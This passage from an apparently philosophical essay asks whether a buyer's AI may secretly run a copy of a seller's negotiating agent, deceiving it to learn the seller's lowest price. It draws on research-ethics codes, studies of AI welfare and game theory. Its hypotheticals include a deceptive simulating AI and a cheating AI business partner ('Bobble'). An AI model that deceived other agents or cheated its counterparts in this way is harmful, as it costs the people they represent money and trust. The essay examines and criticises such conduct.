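One possible standard for judging the risk is ordinary human life, in which haggling over a price and having an offer turned down are unremarkable. The University of Portland's *Minimal Risk* page adds that a minimal-risk study must not cause stress beyond everyday levels or try to cause lasting negative changes in a person. A study of the copy would pass the second test too easily, because the copy doesn't exist long enough for a negative change to last. The first test works only if what is mild for a human is also mild for the copy, and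 nobody knows whether it is.

A simulated subject's risk could also be measured against the life of the original. Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) discusses *whole brain emulation*, which means copying a brain's structure into software in enough detail to reproduce how it works. Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. In his example, quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, someone who does it to an emulated mouse is acting on the same cruel impulse. By the same reasoning, a negotiation that would be routine for the seller's agent is routine for its copy.

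This seems the better standard, but if the seller's agent is miserable whenever it bargains, then misery is ordinary for it, and the standard allows the predictor to make the copy just as miserable. Human research has the same problem if the subjects' own lives set the standard, because researchers could then expose people with dangerous or painful lives to more danger and pain than other subjects. A careful predictor should use whichever standard allows less risk.

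Somebody must also estimate how likely distress is and how bad it would be. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (Wolfson, 2026) describes a paradox in which finding out whether an AI system is conscious requires experiments that may harm it. The buyer's AI would have the same problem if it ran trial copies to see how they react, because those copies would bear the risk it was trying to measure.

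### Precautions in a study of language models

Tagliabue and Dung (2025) faced this problem in practice in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They placed three of Anthropic's Claude models in a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. The letters in one room criticized and belittled the model. Those in the other rooms offered topics the model had said it liked, coding problems, and repetitive tasks. They tested which letters the models would choose to read, and whether charging or paying them coins to enter a room would change their choices.

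The authors considered leaving out the harsh letters but concluded that they could not study trade-offs without them. They ran pilot tests to decide how harsh the letters should be. The models reacted to very mild criticism much as they did to neutral letters, and extreme language could make them refuse to continue, so the authors made the letters as negative as the experiment needed. They also relied on the models' ability to avoid the hostile room, although in one condition a model earned ten times as many coins for entering that room as for entering its favorite. The software had an emergency stop button and time limits, but the authors present these as general safety features of the platform, not as protections for the models.

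The model could not avoid the hostile letters entirely, because each session began with a tour of all four rooms that showed it the first 25 words of every letter. The results also show that reactions are hard to predict from a pilot test. In one of the ten sessions in which Claude Opus 4 could earn coins, it forbade itself to visit any more rooms, wrote of its "frustration" with its own overthinking, and ended up in the hallway. Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether such behavior is evidence about the model's welfare.

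They defend the experiment by arguing that research like theirs could protect many future AI systems. In a note, they admit that most people would reject this reason for painful experiments on humans who had not consented. They think the two cases should not be treated as directly analogous, because so little is known about whether language models can be harmed or can consent.

The buyer's AI could easily copy some of these precautions. It could begin with polite, ordinary offers, avoid threats, and let the copy walk away, which would also be informative because the original might do the same. The Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* presents simulated testing as a way to make tests more ethical, partly because it could reduce the participants' risk of suffering. A predictor can control a copy's surroundings more closely than any psychologist can control a laboratory,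 but it has less freedom to change the copy itself. Removing the copy's capacity for distress would protect it, but if distress affects how the original bargains, the altered copy would predict the original's behavior less accurately.

The same control also makes the copy very exposed. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) starts from a definition by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis: one party is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. The copy needs the run to continue and to be bearable, and only the predictor can provide either. Chomanski points out that adults usually choose to depend on others, as when they board a plane, whereas an emulated mind never had the chance to refuse.

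Chomanski argues that creating such a mind can be permissible. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a person, on condition that a man named Balthasar holds a device that can alter or kill that person at any time. Balthasar may accept if he will always act justly, but not if he enjoys cruelty. Real people fall somewhere in between, so the answer for them depends on what reasons they have to behave well. A buyer's AI does not aim to hurt the copy, but it gains from a good prediction and loses nothing if the copy suffers.

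Chomanski also doesn't expect much help from ethics committees, since he finds little solid evidence that they protect subjects. He would rather have agencies compete to sell protection to emulated minds, which could pay out of their earnings and switch agencies if the service was poor. A copy that exists for a few minutes and doesn't know it is a copy can't hire an agency. His suggestion for emulated animals, that outsiders could sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, would suit such a copy better, as long as someone outside the buyer's company can find out about the run.

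### Ending the run

The risks discussed so far arise during the run, but ending the run may also harm the copy. Sandberg says in Live Science that death is bad because it stops experience for good, but that it seems less bad for an emulation with a backup, which loses only part of its life.

On the first view, ending the run deprives the copy of everything it would have gone on to experience. That harm is about as great as any could be, and the predictor knows it will happen. A run could therefore count as minimal risk only if the predictor let the copy continue afterwards, however pleasant the negotiation was.

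On the second view, the original serves as the copy's backup. It has the same memories, plans and character, so only a few minutes of bargaining are lost when the run ends. A patient whose anesthetic wipes out the ten minutes before an operation loses about as much, and hardly anyone would call that a death. This argument is more convincing for a short run than for a long one, because over time the copy acquires experiences and attachments that the original doesn't have.

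It also assumes that the original's survival is a kind of survival for the copy. Tagliabue and Dung mention an argument, from recent work by Chalmers and others, that each conversation with a language model produces a distinct individual. If so, the original's survival doesn't benefit the copy. But the original may be just as short-lived, since it would also end when its conversation did. Ending the run would then be ordinary by the standard of the original's life, which is another reason not to rely on that standard alone.

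The predictor could reduce the risk by saving the copy's final state instead of deleting it. That would turn a possible death into a pause, as long as there was a real prospect of someone restarting the copy. Otherwise, saving it would be hardly better for the copy than deletion.

### Ten thousand runs

Suppose that ending a run is harmless, and that each run carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious distress. One run looks acceptable, at least beside the risks of an ordinary day. But a buyer's AI may want many runs. If the seller's agent behaves somewhat randomly, the predictor might test 100 possible prices and run 100 copies at each to see how often they accept. If each run creates a new subject, the expected number of seriously distressed copies is

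10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10.

If each of 10,000 independent runs has a 0.1% chance of seriously distressing the copy, the chance that no copy is seriously distressed is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The predictor is therefore almost certain to cause serious distress, even though each run is very probably harmless.

The runs may not be independent. Perhaps the 1 in 1,000 reflects doubt about whether bargaining can distress this kind of agent at all. Then there is a 99.9 percent chance that no copy suffers and a 0.1 percent chance that all 10,000 do. The expected number of copies that suffer is still 10, but if distress can be observed, a trial of a few hundred copies would now give good warning, because it would show distress in either all of them or none.

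The federal definition of minimal risk applies to each subject separately. It compares the risks of the research with those of a person's daily life, and adding more people to a study doesn't make it riskier for any one of them. A study can therefore meet the definition and still be expected to harm ten people. The University of Nevada, Reno explains that risks must also be reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the expected knowledge. A committee can hardly judge this without considering how many people are likely to be hurt.

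In human research, the cost of finding and paying subjects keeps this gap small. Copies of a model cost little, and it is easy to create a great many without noticing. In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave four language models a 42-item well-being questionnaire, putting each item to a fresh instance. Their results cover about 450 completed questionnaires, or some 19,000 conversations. If each conversation is a new individual, this modest study had more subjects than most psychologists will test in a career. The items were mild, so the number alone is not alarming, but a predictor could run 19,000 hostile negotiations just as easily.

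A shorter run is safer only if the chance of distress shrinks with it. A 1 in 1,000 chance of serious distress in a day amounts to one bad day in about three years, which many people would recognize as ordinary life. The same chance in a one-minute run amounts to serious distress more than once per day of running time.

### Which simulations could pass

The buyer's original plan could meet the standard of minimal risk if ending the run is not a serious harm. It uses one copy, two civil offers and no threats, and the session is the kind of work the seller's agent does anyway. Even with 100 possible prices, the predictor would not need thousands of copies if the agent behaves predictably. It could keep raising its offer to a single copy, or halve the range of prices with each new copy and finish in seven runs.

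A simulation that depends on distress could not pass. To learn how much pressure the seller's agent can take, a predictor might tell the copy that its principal will be ruined unless it sells today. A kidnapper's negotiator might let a copy of the family's agent believe that a hostage is about to die. The fear produces the information in these cases, so the predictor can't make the run milder without losing what it wants to know. The APA's rule against deceiving people about research likely to cause severe emotional distress would exclude such a run even if it happened only once. A long simulation, in which the copy forms plans and attachments before the predictor deletes it, would fail because of what the copy loses, unless one is confident that the original's survival makes up for the loss. A mild negotiation repeated 10,000 times might satisfy the definition in every run, but a committee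 that counted the ten expected cases would have to ask what the knowledge was worth.

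## Whether the knowledge gained serves the public

A committee judging the value of knowledge also has to ask who will be able to use it. Any doctor who treats asthma can read the results of the asthma study, but the buyer's AI gives its results only to the buyer.

Research ethicists generally hold that research on people must promise knowledge useful to society, a condition called the *social value requirement*. Even if the risk was tiny, a deceived subject could complain that she gave up her time, that the researchers lied to her, and that she may get nothing from the results. If the study meets the requirement, the researchers can reply that other people stand to gain something important, but if nobody else does, they have used her for their own purposes.

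### A fact about one seller

The Common Rule, the US federal policy that protects research subjects, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". *Generalizable knowledge* means findings meant to hold beyond the individuals studied, so a doctor who looks for the cause of one patient's fever isn't doing research, though the work is valuable. The definition determines which activities the rules cover, not which are worthwhile, so a psychologist's study of a trivial theory about people in general counts as research even if it has no value.

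The buyer's AI isn't doing research in this sense, because its purpose is to learn a fact about one seller. The buyer claimed the scientist's permission to deceive, so she now needs a different justification, even though rules that cover only research wouldn't forbid what her AI does.

In *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000), Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, three bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, list seven requirements in the order in which they arise during a study. Value comes first and informed consent sixth. They require value because a worthless study takes limited resources from better research, and because researchers exploit people if they expose them to possible harm with no possible benefit to society or science. Their examples of worthless research include studies whose results have already been proved, don't generalize, or are unlikely to be shared.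 They argue that society must gain knowledge from research, which requires researchers to share their results, though not necessarily in a journal.

Learning the seller's reservation price doesn't serve the public, because the number doesn't generalize and the buyer's plan works only if she keeps it secret. If she published it before making her offer, the seller could give its agent new instructions. Rival buyers would learn that anything above $60,000 might be enough, and their bids could eliminate her advantage. Publishing after the sale would do her little harm, but by then hardly anyone could use the number. *Open to the public*, an article on medical publishing, argues that even a journal's paywall weakens the ethical case for a study, because limited access limits its social value.

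### When the subject agrees to take part

Codes of research ethics differ on how strict the requirement is. The Nuremberg Code, part of the 1947 judgment against Nazi doctors, requires an experiment to promise "fruitful results for the good of society". The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code, requires only that a study's importance outweigh its risks and burdens. *The social value of clinical research* points out that this rule doesn't necessarily prevent futile research. Doctors and ethicists still disagree about how strict the requirement should be. According to *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research*, the 2016 guidelines of an international council of medical organizations call social and scientific value "the fundamental justification" for research. A draft revision of the Declaration of Helsinki also mentioned social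 value, but the drafters deleted the passage after complaints that it was vague.

In *The Social Value Requirement Reconsidered* (2014), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer doubts that the requirement has a sound basis and rejects both of the usual reasons for it. He argues that the argument from limited resources has little relevance to commercial research, which doesn't use public money, and that subjects who benefit from taking part may not be exploited even if society learns nothing. He also doubts that public trust or the integrity of doctors who do research could justify the requirement.

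In a lecture, *Exploitation in Clinical Research* (2014), Wertheimer imagines an American company that tests a diabetes drug on untreated patients in India, intends to sell it in rich countries, and offers the participants treatment after the trial. If these patients consent and benefit, he asks, why must their fellow citizens benefit too? A similar question applies to dangerous jobs, which people may do for pay even if the product is of no great use to society.

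David Wendler and Annette Rid defended the requirement in 2017 and concluded that it applies to the great majority of clinical studies. In *The Social Value Misconception in Clinical Research*, Earl, Dawson and Rid (2024) agree with the case for promoting social value and add that altruistic volunteers may be mistaken about how much good a study will do. A defender can also question the comparison with dangerous jobs. A volunteer can adopt a study's aim as her own if the study could help patients, but if it is useless and she takes part only for the money, her risk is only a means to somebody's financial end.

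As Earl and colleagues point out, even Wertheimer accepted that studies recruiting altruistic volunteers need some minimum of social value. After he was diagnosed with leukemia, he joined a trial himself, partly to help other patients, but it enrolled too few people to produce meaningful results. He later wrote that he might not have joined if the researchers had told him about this risk.

Wertheimer's argument against the requirement doesn't help the buyer, because it depends on subjects who agree to take part and who benefit. In the lecture, he distinguishes two kinds of exploitation. In one, both sides gain and consent, as when a passing driver charges $200 for two minutes' work pulling a car out of a snowbank. In the other, which he calls a "no-brainer", the exploiter harms someone who hasn't consented. The copy hasn't consented to anything, even if it benefits from the run, as the buyer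 might argue, because it wouldn't otherwise have existed. A run that doesn't harm the copy fits neither category, so his argument doesn't show that such a run is permissible.

A study's social value matters more when its subjects haven't consented. Someone who counts pedestrians at a crossing doesn't need their consent, because counting them infringes no rights. If a study infringes a right in a minor way and asking for consent is impracticable, its social value may outweigh the infringement. If lying to the copy can wrong it, the buyer needs such a justification. She then needs social value more than a scientist with willing, well-paid volunteers does, but she has less of it to offer.

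### Companies that keep their results

The buyer could reply that companies study people all the time and keep the results to themselves. Internet companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a page to different users and compare the results, and hardly anyone demands that they publish what they learn. Google once ran 41 experiments to find out which shade of blue made users more likely to click on advertisements, according to KevinMD (2014), a medical commentary site.

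But these companies aren't relying on the research defense. According to KevinMD, product tests normally fall outside the Common Rule because they aren't designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. If the test of blue links is acceptable, that is probably because a link has to be some color and nobody told users anything false about it. It doesn't follow that a company may deceive people whenever it wants information for its own use.

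Drug companies are a better example for the buyer, because their trials put people at risk and the companies may keep some of the data confidential. Emanuel and colleagues would insist that the companies share the results. A more lenient view might allow some confidentiality, because the subjects have normally consented and the trial may lead to a useful medicine. The buyer's AI produces nothing comparable for other people to use.

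### The Facebook experiment

In January 2012, Facebook ran a one-week experiment involving 689,003 users that was both a product test and published science. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock asked whether people's emotions spread to others online without direct interaction. Kramer worked at Facebook and the other two at Cornell University.

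Facebook showed one group of these users fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words in their news feeds, and another group fewer containing negative words. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out, depending on the user. For comparison, Facebook left posts out of other users' feeds at random. Software then counted the positive and negative words in what the users wrote.

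Kramer and colleagues found that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts and more negative ones, and that people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The effects were very small. Seeing fewer positive posts lowered the share of positive words people wrote by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the largest effect in the study was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The sample was so large that chance is unlikely to explain the main results, but the word counts don't prove that anyone's mood changed. Someone who has just read a friend's bad news may write more soberly without feeling worse.

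The paper caused an outcry when it appeared in June 2014. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook Bit by Bit, critics objected mainly that the users had consented only to Facebook's ordinary terms of service and that no independent body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. Facebook and the lead author both apologized. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler write in *Unexpected expectations* (2019) that the reaction surprised the researchers, the journal and the company.

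The researchers told the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that Facebook had conducted the experiment "for internal purposes", and that Cornell's ethics committee had therefore decided it did not fall under the university's program for protecting research subjects. Social Science Space (2014) adds that the academics received only anonymized data, which exempted them from review.

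PNAS's editors explained why they had published the study in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which Retraction Watch reproduced. The journal's policy is to follow the Common Rule, but Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to do so, and the rule didn't prevent the researchers from using its data. The editors had therefore thought it appropriate to publish, but they were concerned that Facebook's methods might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal thus considered the experiment for publication as a contribution to science, although Cornell had treated it as an internal matter when deciding whether to review it.

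KevinMD says the controversy wouldn't have arisen if Facebook had wanted only to learn how to manipulate its users' emotions for its own purposes. This gives companies an odd incentive to keep their findings secret, because they can avoid criticism that way. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, describes an earlier, larger experiment, a 2012 study of how news spreads in which Facebook's researchers randomly blocked some status updates for a pool of about 250 million users.

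If changing the feeds wronged the users, it would have wronged them just as much had the results stayed secret. Publishing the results at least let other people learn from them, so the social value requirement counts in favor of publication. But publication could not give the users the choice or the independent review they had missed.

### What publishing the prices would add

The buyer's company could publish its simulation results too, once each sale is complete. Economists might well want them, because they can see sale prices but rarely the lowest price a seller would have taken. One such number is nearly useless, but from 10,000 of them economists might learn how a whole market works, or how agents built on the same AI model tend to bargain. This seems to be the best way to connect strategic prediction with generalizable knowledge.

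The connection would have to be planned from the start. Medical researchers sometimes defend a study that is too small to settle anything by saying that somebody may later combine it with others. Emanuel and colleagues reject this defense because whether a study is ethical can't depend on research that nobody has done yet. By the same reasoning, the buyer can't justify today's run by imagining what an economist might do with her records. She would need a question that the runs could answer, a commitment to publish and a suitable sample. Her current sample isn't random, because it includes only sellers who happen to own something she wants.

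A scientist would also stop much sooner. Suppose half of all sellers have a reservation price of $60,000 and half have one of $80,000, and a researcher wants to know the average. The standard error, a measure of how far off the estimate is likely to be, after *n* runs is

$10,000 / √*n*.

It is $1,000 after 100 runs and $100 after 10,000. At that point, one more run would reduce it by about half a cent. Researchers looking for rare patterns of behavior would need more data, but they too would eventually learn very little from another run. The buyer would still expect to gain $9,500 from the next run, because she is about to deal with a different seller.

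Publication can also disguise a commercial motive. Earl and colleagues describe ADVANTAGE, a trial in which Merck gave patients either its painkiller rofecoxib or an older drug, naproxen. Its stated purpose was to learn more about rofecoxib's side effects on the stomach and bowel, but marketing executives had designed it mainly to get an important group of doctors to try rofecoxib. Merck's own head of research called the trial "intellectually redundant", since the company started a more rigorous trial of the same question shortly afterwards. A medical journal still published the results in 2003.

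A study done for profit can still be valuable, as many trials paid for by drug companies are. ADVANTAGE was objectionable because its marketing aim had shaped the study. One could test the buyer's claim by asking whether her company would have run the same simulations, on the same sellers and as many times, if it could never use the prices in a negotiation. If not, the published data are a by-product, and they justify the runs only if they are useful enough to have made the runs worthwhile on their own.

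Herrera (2001), in *Ethics, Deception, and ‘Those Milgram Experiments’*, would probably warn against asking too much here. He thinks it unfair to expect psychologists to predict exactly how a study will be useful, since its value may not be clear for years. He adds that review boards tempt researchers to exaggerate when they demand impressive benefits. This is a reasonable defense of scientists who make modest claims. The buyer's records might also turn out to matter, but only people allowed to see them could discover an unexpected use for them.

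The buyer also has a reason to withhold the most useful findings. Suppose her simulations show that agents built on a certain model give up their last $5,000 if someone tells them the buyer has a train to catch. Sellers would want to know this, and the agents' developers could correct the fault, as developers do when safety tests expose a weakness in an AI model. Publishing the finding would benefit the public, including the sellers, but it would also end the buyer's advantage, so she is more likely to publish the average prices and withhold this finding.

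### Whether better prediction improves markets

The buyer could drop the claim that the public learns anything and argue instead that the public benefits from how she uses the information. Bargaining sometimes fails because one side misjudges the other, even though a sale would have made both better off. Someone who knows the other side's reservation price can avoid this mistake. If many buyers could do so, more goods would end up with the people who value them most, which economists would call a more efficient market.

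This doesn't apply to the original example, because the sale would have gone ahead without a simulation.

The argument works better if there is a 70 percent chance that the reservation price is $60,000. Without a simulation, the buyer then does best to offer $61,000, as long as the seller's agent doesn't suspect that it is a copy, but a seller with the higher reservation price refuses. A good that is worth $110,000 to her then stays with someone who would have sold it for $80,000, and a possible gain of $30,000 is lost. Since this happens 30 percent of the time, the average loss is

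0.3 × $30,000 = $9,000.

A secret simulation prevents this loss. When the copy refuses $61,000, the buyer's AI offers the original $80,000 and the sale goes ahead. No seller is worse off, because those with the lower reservation price get $61,000 either way. Anyone who judges the simulation only by the total gains from trade should approve of it, provided that the harm to the copy is smaller than the gain.

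But the whole $9,000 goes to the buyer, since the other seller gets exactly the lowest price it would accept. The buyer is part of society, and an economist would count her gain like anyone else's. But the social value requirement exists so that researchers can justify a study to a subject who has borne a burden for others. If the researchers' own profit were enough to justify it, almost any lucrative study would pass. Herrera holds that the trade-off makes sense only if subjects and society get something that offsets the deception and that they couldn't have gotten without it. Here, the copy gets nothing and society gets only the buyer's profit.

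The buyer's profit from simulating is also a poor guide to whether it increases the total gains from trade. When the two reservation prices are equally likely, simulating earns her an extra $9,500 and adds nothing to the total. When the lower price has a 70 percent chance, simulating earns her an extra $9,000 and adds $9,000 to the total. So she has slightly more reason to simulate when it benefits nobody else and costs the seller money. A buyer who cared about efficiency would simulate only when a sale was likely to fail otherwise.

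If simulation became common, it could bring wider benefits than this one sale, for instance by reducing delays and failed negotiations throughout a market. But sellers would come to expect it, and an agent that even modestly suspects it is a copy has reason to refuse $61,000. The predictions would then no longer reveal reservation prices, and some of the sales they were meant to save would fail.

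The efficiency argument is more convincing in the case of Alice, the investor who could simulate Bobble's AI, because the gain came from a deal that mistrust would otherwise have prevented. If simulations often helped strangers trust each other, the public might benefit considerably, even if nobody published the results.

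## Using the knowledge against the one who was deceived

The investigators in the asthma study could publish their findings whether or not the saline made anyone wheeze, and nothing they published cost a patient money. A striking result may help a scientist's career, but scientists normally have no stake in a subject's losing. Perhaps for that reason, neither the Belmont conditions nor Standard 8.07 addresses cases where the deceiver has one. The buyer's AI often has a stake in the seller's losing, because what it learns from the copy may make the buyer money only by costing the seller the same amount.

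### Who pays for the prediction

Suppose, as in the first version of the example, that the seller's agent accepts an offer exactly equal to its reservation price, so the low offer is $60,000 instead of $61,000. For the buyer who values the good at $110,000, a simulation then raises the average gain from $30,000 to

½ × $50,000 + ½ × $30,000 = $40,000.

The extra $10,000 comes from sellers with the lower reservation price, who make up half of all sellers and lose $20,000 each.

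A second buyer values the same good at $90,000. Offering $80,000 always earns her $10,000, while offering $60,000 earns her $30,000 half the time, or $15,000 on average. So she offers $60,000, and half of her negotiations fail. With a simulation, she buys every time and gains $20,000 on average. No seller is worse off, which was also true when the lower reservation price was 70 percent likely.

| | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Negotiations that end in a sale |
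|---|---|---|---|
| Good worth $110,000 to the buyer, no simulation | $30,000 | $10,000 | All |
| Good worth $110,000 to the buyer, simulation | $40,000 | $0 | All |
| Good worth $90,000 to the buyer, no simulation | $15,000 | $0 | Half |
| Good worth $90,000 to the buyer, simulation | $20,000 | $0 | All |

For a buyer who doesn't simulate, the two offers are equally good if she values the good at $100,000. If a buyer values it more than that, the simulation is worth $10,000 to her, all of which comes from sellers. If she values it between $80,000 and $100,000, the simulation is worth half the difference between her valuation and $80,000, and the gain comes entirely from sales that would otherwise have failed. The copy has the same experience in both cases, since it hears the same offers and cannot tell which kind of buyer it is helping.

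### What the information is worth

Kovařík and colleagues have a general measure of what a simulator gains, which they call the value of information of simulation. If *p*(*b*) is the probability that the other player makes the move *b*, the value is

Σ *p*(*b*) max *u*(*a*, *b*) − max Σ *p*(*b*) *u*(*a*, *b*),

where the sums run over the other player's moves and each maximum is over the simulator's own moves *a*. The first half is what the simulator earns on average if it sees each move and then picks its best reply. The second half is the most it can earn by picking one reply in advance. In the bargaining example, the seller's move is the lowest offer that his agent will accept. The value is $40,000 − $30,000 = $10,000 for the first buyer and $20,000 − $15,000 = $5,000 for the second.

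This formula includes only the simulator's payoff. If running the copy cost $8,000, the first buyer would still run it, and she and the seller together would end up $8,000 poorer.

The case of Alice and Bobble shows how the measure works when the other side can choose how to behave. An honest AI earns each side $25,000, while a cheating one costs Alice $100,000 and earns Bobble $150,000. Let *q* be the chance that the AI cheats. If Alice trusts it blindly, she can expect

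$25,000 (1 − *q*) − $100,000 *q*.

If she pays $7,000 for a simulation, she deals only with an honest AI and can expect

$25,000 (1 − *q*) − $7,000.

The two are equal when *q* is 7 percent. If Bobble cheated more often than that, Alice would never trust it blindly, and Bobble would gain nothing by cheating. If it cheated less often, she would always trust it blindly and save her $7,000, and Bobble would gain most by cheating every time.

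Bobble does a similar calculation about Alice. Honesty earns it $25,000, and cheating earns it $150,000 whenever she hasn't simulated. The two choices earn the same on average if she skips the simulation one time in six.

At this equilibrium the value of information is $7,000, the same as the cost of the simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the two must be equal whenever the simulator simulates only some of the time. A cheaper simulation therefore doesn't make Alice simulate more often. At $3,500 she would still simulate five times out of six, but Bobble's AI would cheat only 3.5 percent of the time.

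Alice uses what she learns against Bobble too. In nearly 6 percent of their encounters, she walks away after finding that the AI would cheat, which costs Bobble $150,000, but Bobble had no right to that money. By contrast, the seller with the lower reservation price loses $20,000 even though that seller planned only to make a good sale.

### Games in which simulation does damage

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the zero-sum case with a guessing game in which two players each pick a whole number from 1 to *N*. If the numbers match, the second player pays the first player a dollar. Otherwise, the first player pays the second a dollar. With ten numbers, the first player loses an average of 80 cents a round without simulation, but wins a dollar every round if they can simulate the second player for free.

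There are also games in which simulation benefits only the player whose move it reveals. In the following game, the simulator chooses a row and the other player chooses a column. The simulator's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the second player whichever row the simulator picks, so the simulator plays Down and gets 2, while the second player gets 1. But suppose the second player expects the simulator to see the move before replying. The simulator would answer Left with Down, which gives the second player 1, and Right with Up, which gives the second player 2. So the second player chooses Right, and the simulator gets 1 instead of 2. This can happen even when simulation is free and optional.

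A buyer who always simulated could have the same trouble, because her plan depends on the seller not expecting it. If he knew that she simulated, and knew what the good was worth to her, he could build an agent that refused anything below $109,000. Her AI would discover this, and her best reply would be to pay $109,000 and keep $1,000.

Simulation hurts both players in a third kind of game, where cooperation requires one of them to keep a secret. One player proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. The partner would keep the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means jail, so without simulation the first player doesn't try to steal the money, and the business goes ahead. If the first player can cheaply simulate the partner's choice of password, the partner expects a theft and refuses to join.

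How much a simulation reveals also matters. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* considers an AI whose random choices Alice cannot predict, even by simulating it, so she learns only how often it would cheat. As with the robot that is barely worth trusting, simulating this AI isn't worthwhile. But if Alice doesn't simulate it, the owner's best plan is to cheat her outright, so she walks away, as she would if simulation were impossible.

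The result improves if Alice can trust the AI partially, for example by using a more secure but less profitable bank. The AI must then be honest about 88 percent of the time to win her full trust, and both sides can profit. Learning only the odds of each move can also be better than learning the exact move when privacy matters, because someone who discovers only that a partner picks passwords at random still can't open the account.

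### Gains that don't reach the copy

When game theorists say that a simulation makes both players better off, they mean the real players, Alice and Bobble. The copy of Bobble that Alice's programmer ran in a sandbox doesn't get Bobble's $25,000, just as treating a patient's identical twin doesn't treat the patient. Even in the honest scheme of nested simulations, only the real pair receives money.

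The buyer lied only to the copy, but the $20,000 loss falls on the seller alone. Deception and loss are split in the same way when a rival firm tricks a secretary into revealing the lowest price her employer would take. She loses no money and he was never deceived, yet both have good reason to be angry. He lost a bargaining position through a trick, and the firm used her to cause the loss while she was working for him. The example counts against an argument the buyer might make, that the copy and the seller each have only half a complaint.

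The copy resembles the secretary. It spends the whole run trying to earn money for its principal, but its efforts cost him $20,000. Whether this is worse for the copy depends on whether something can be bad for someone who never experiences it, which is an old disagreement. If it can be bad for a person that her life's work fails after her death, it can be bad for the copy that its work harms the principal after the run ends. If only experiences matter, the run is equally good or bad for the copy whichever buyer is behind it. The seller still loses money on either view.

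### A right not to be simulated

The seller might object to the simulation even if it cost him nothing. In *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, Young (2026) proposes that people have a claim against others who create or use an interactive simulation of them without authorization. He draws on *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, in which an engineer, Geordi La Forge, asks the ship's computer to simulate Leah Brahms, an expert whose technical records he needs. La Forge grows attached to the simulation, and the real Brahms is furious when she later visits the ship and discovers it.

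La Forge was entitled to read her records, but Young argues that "permission to know is not permission to instantiate". Surveillance lets someone observe a person, and profiling lets them draw conclusions about her. A simulation also gives them something that can answer questions and react as she might, while she has no say in what happens to it.

Young bases the right on a person's authority over the use of her identity, so it doesn't depend on harm. In his limiting case, someone simulates another person, interacts with the simulation once in private, deletes it and never tells anyone. He thinks this may still infringe the right, though only weakly. Commercial use, unequal power and effects on the person's real dealings make the infringement more serious. The buyer's run is brief and private, but it has a commercial purpose and changes what the seller is paid.

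One objection is that people imagine each other all the time, and nobody thinks a negotiator needs permission to rehearse what the other side will say. Young replies that a simulation exists outside the user's mind and responds. This reply is plausible for La Forge but harder to apply to the buyer's AI, because its imagination, if it has one, is itself computation. Forbidding the AI to run a detailed model of the seller's agent may come close to forbidding it to think carefully about that agent.

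Young describes the right as presumptive, meaning that a good enough reason can outweigh it. He accepts that some uses can be legitimate, such as biographical films and satire that depict real people without their consent, or medical training with simulated patients. This makes the proposal easier to accept for those who worry that the right would forbid too much, but the right alone doesn't settle whether the buyer's reason is good enough.

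Chess is a harder case. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) discusses models that imitate a particular person, including existing ones that play like individual chess players. Someone preparing for a tournament could practice against a model of her opponent, take back moves to try others, or have a stronger program search the model for weaknesses. Players already study their opponents' published games, and the paper's main concern about these models is that only one player might have access to one. Using knowledge to defeat an opponent is not a problem in itself, because both players came to defeat each other.

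McIlroy-Young and colleagues are more uneasy about a job candidate who rehearses with a model of the interviewer. The interviewer may benefit if the candidate learns to present her relevant experience clearly, but the candidate may also learn to make up for a lack of merit by exploiting the interviewer's personal history. They point out that learning about other people ordinarily involves some risk, because those people learn about you at the same time. This is usually true of bargaining. A buyer who opens with $60,000 reveals something about herself to the seller, but the seller learns nothing when her AI makes the same offer to a copy of the seller.

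*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026) treats people's control over whether they are simulated separately from the purpose of the simulation. It distinguishes simulations that relieve people of harmful work from those that displace people from their jobs. The people imitated typically have no control in either case, but in the second they also lose their livelihood. The two buyers differ in much the same way, since neither asks the seller's permission but only the first leaves him poorer.

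If Young's right protects a seller who bargains through software, it therefore gives the seller an objection to both buyers. It doesn't protect the copy, because Young treats the simulation as an artifact and gives rights only to the person it represents. It also doesn't explain what is wrong with the seller's loss, because the seller would still have lost $20,000 if the buyer's AI had read the reservation price in the code and nobody had run a copy.

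### Lying to the telephone company

In corporate investigations, deceiving one party to obtain something that another wants kept private is called "pretexting". Ed Whitfield, who chaired the hearing published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), defined it as using fraud, deceit and impersonation to acquire someone's personal records without consent.

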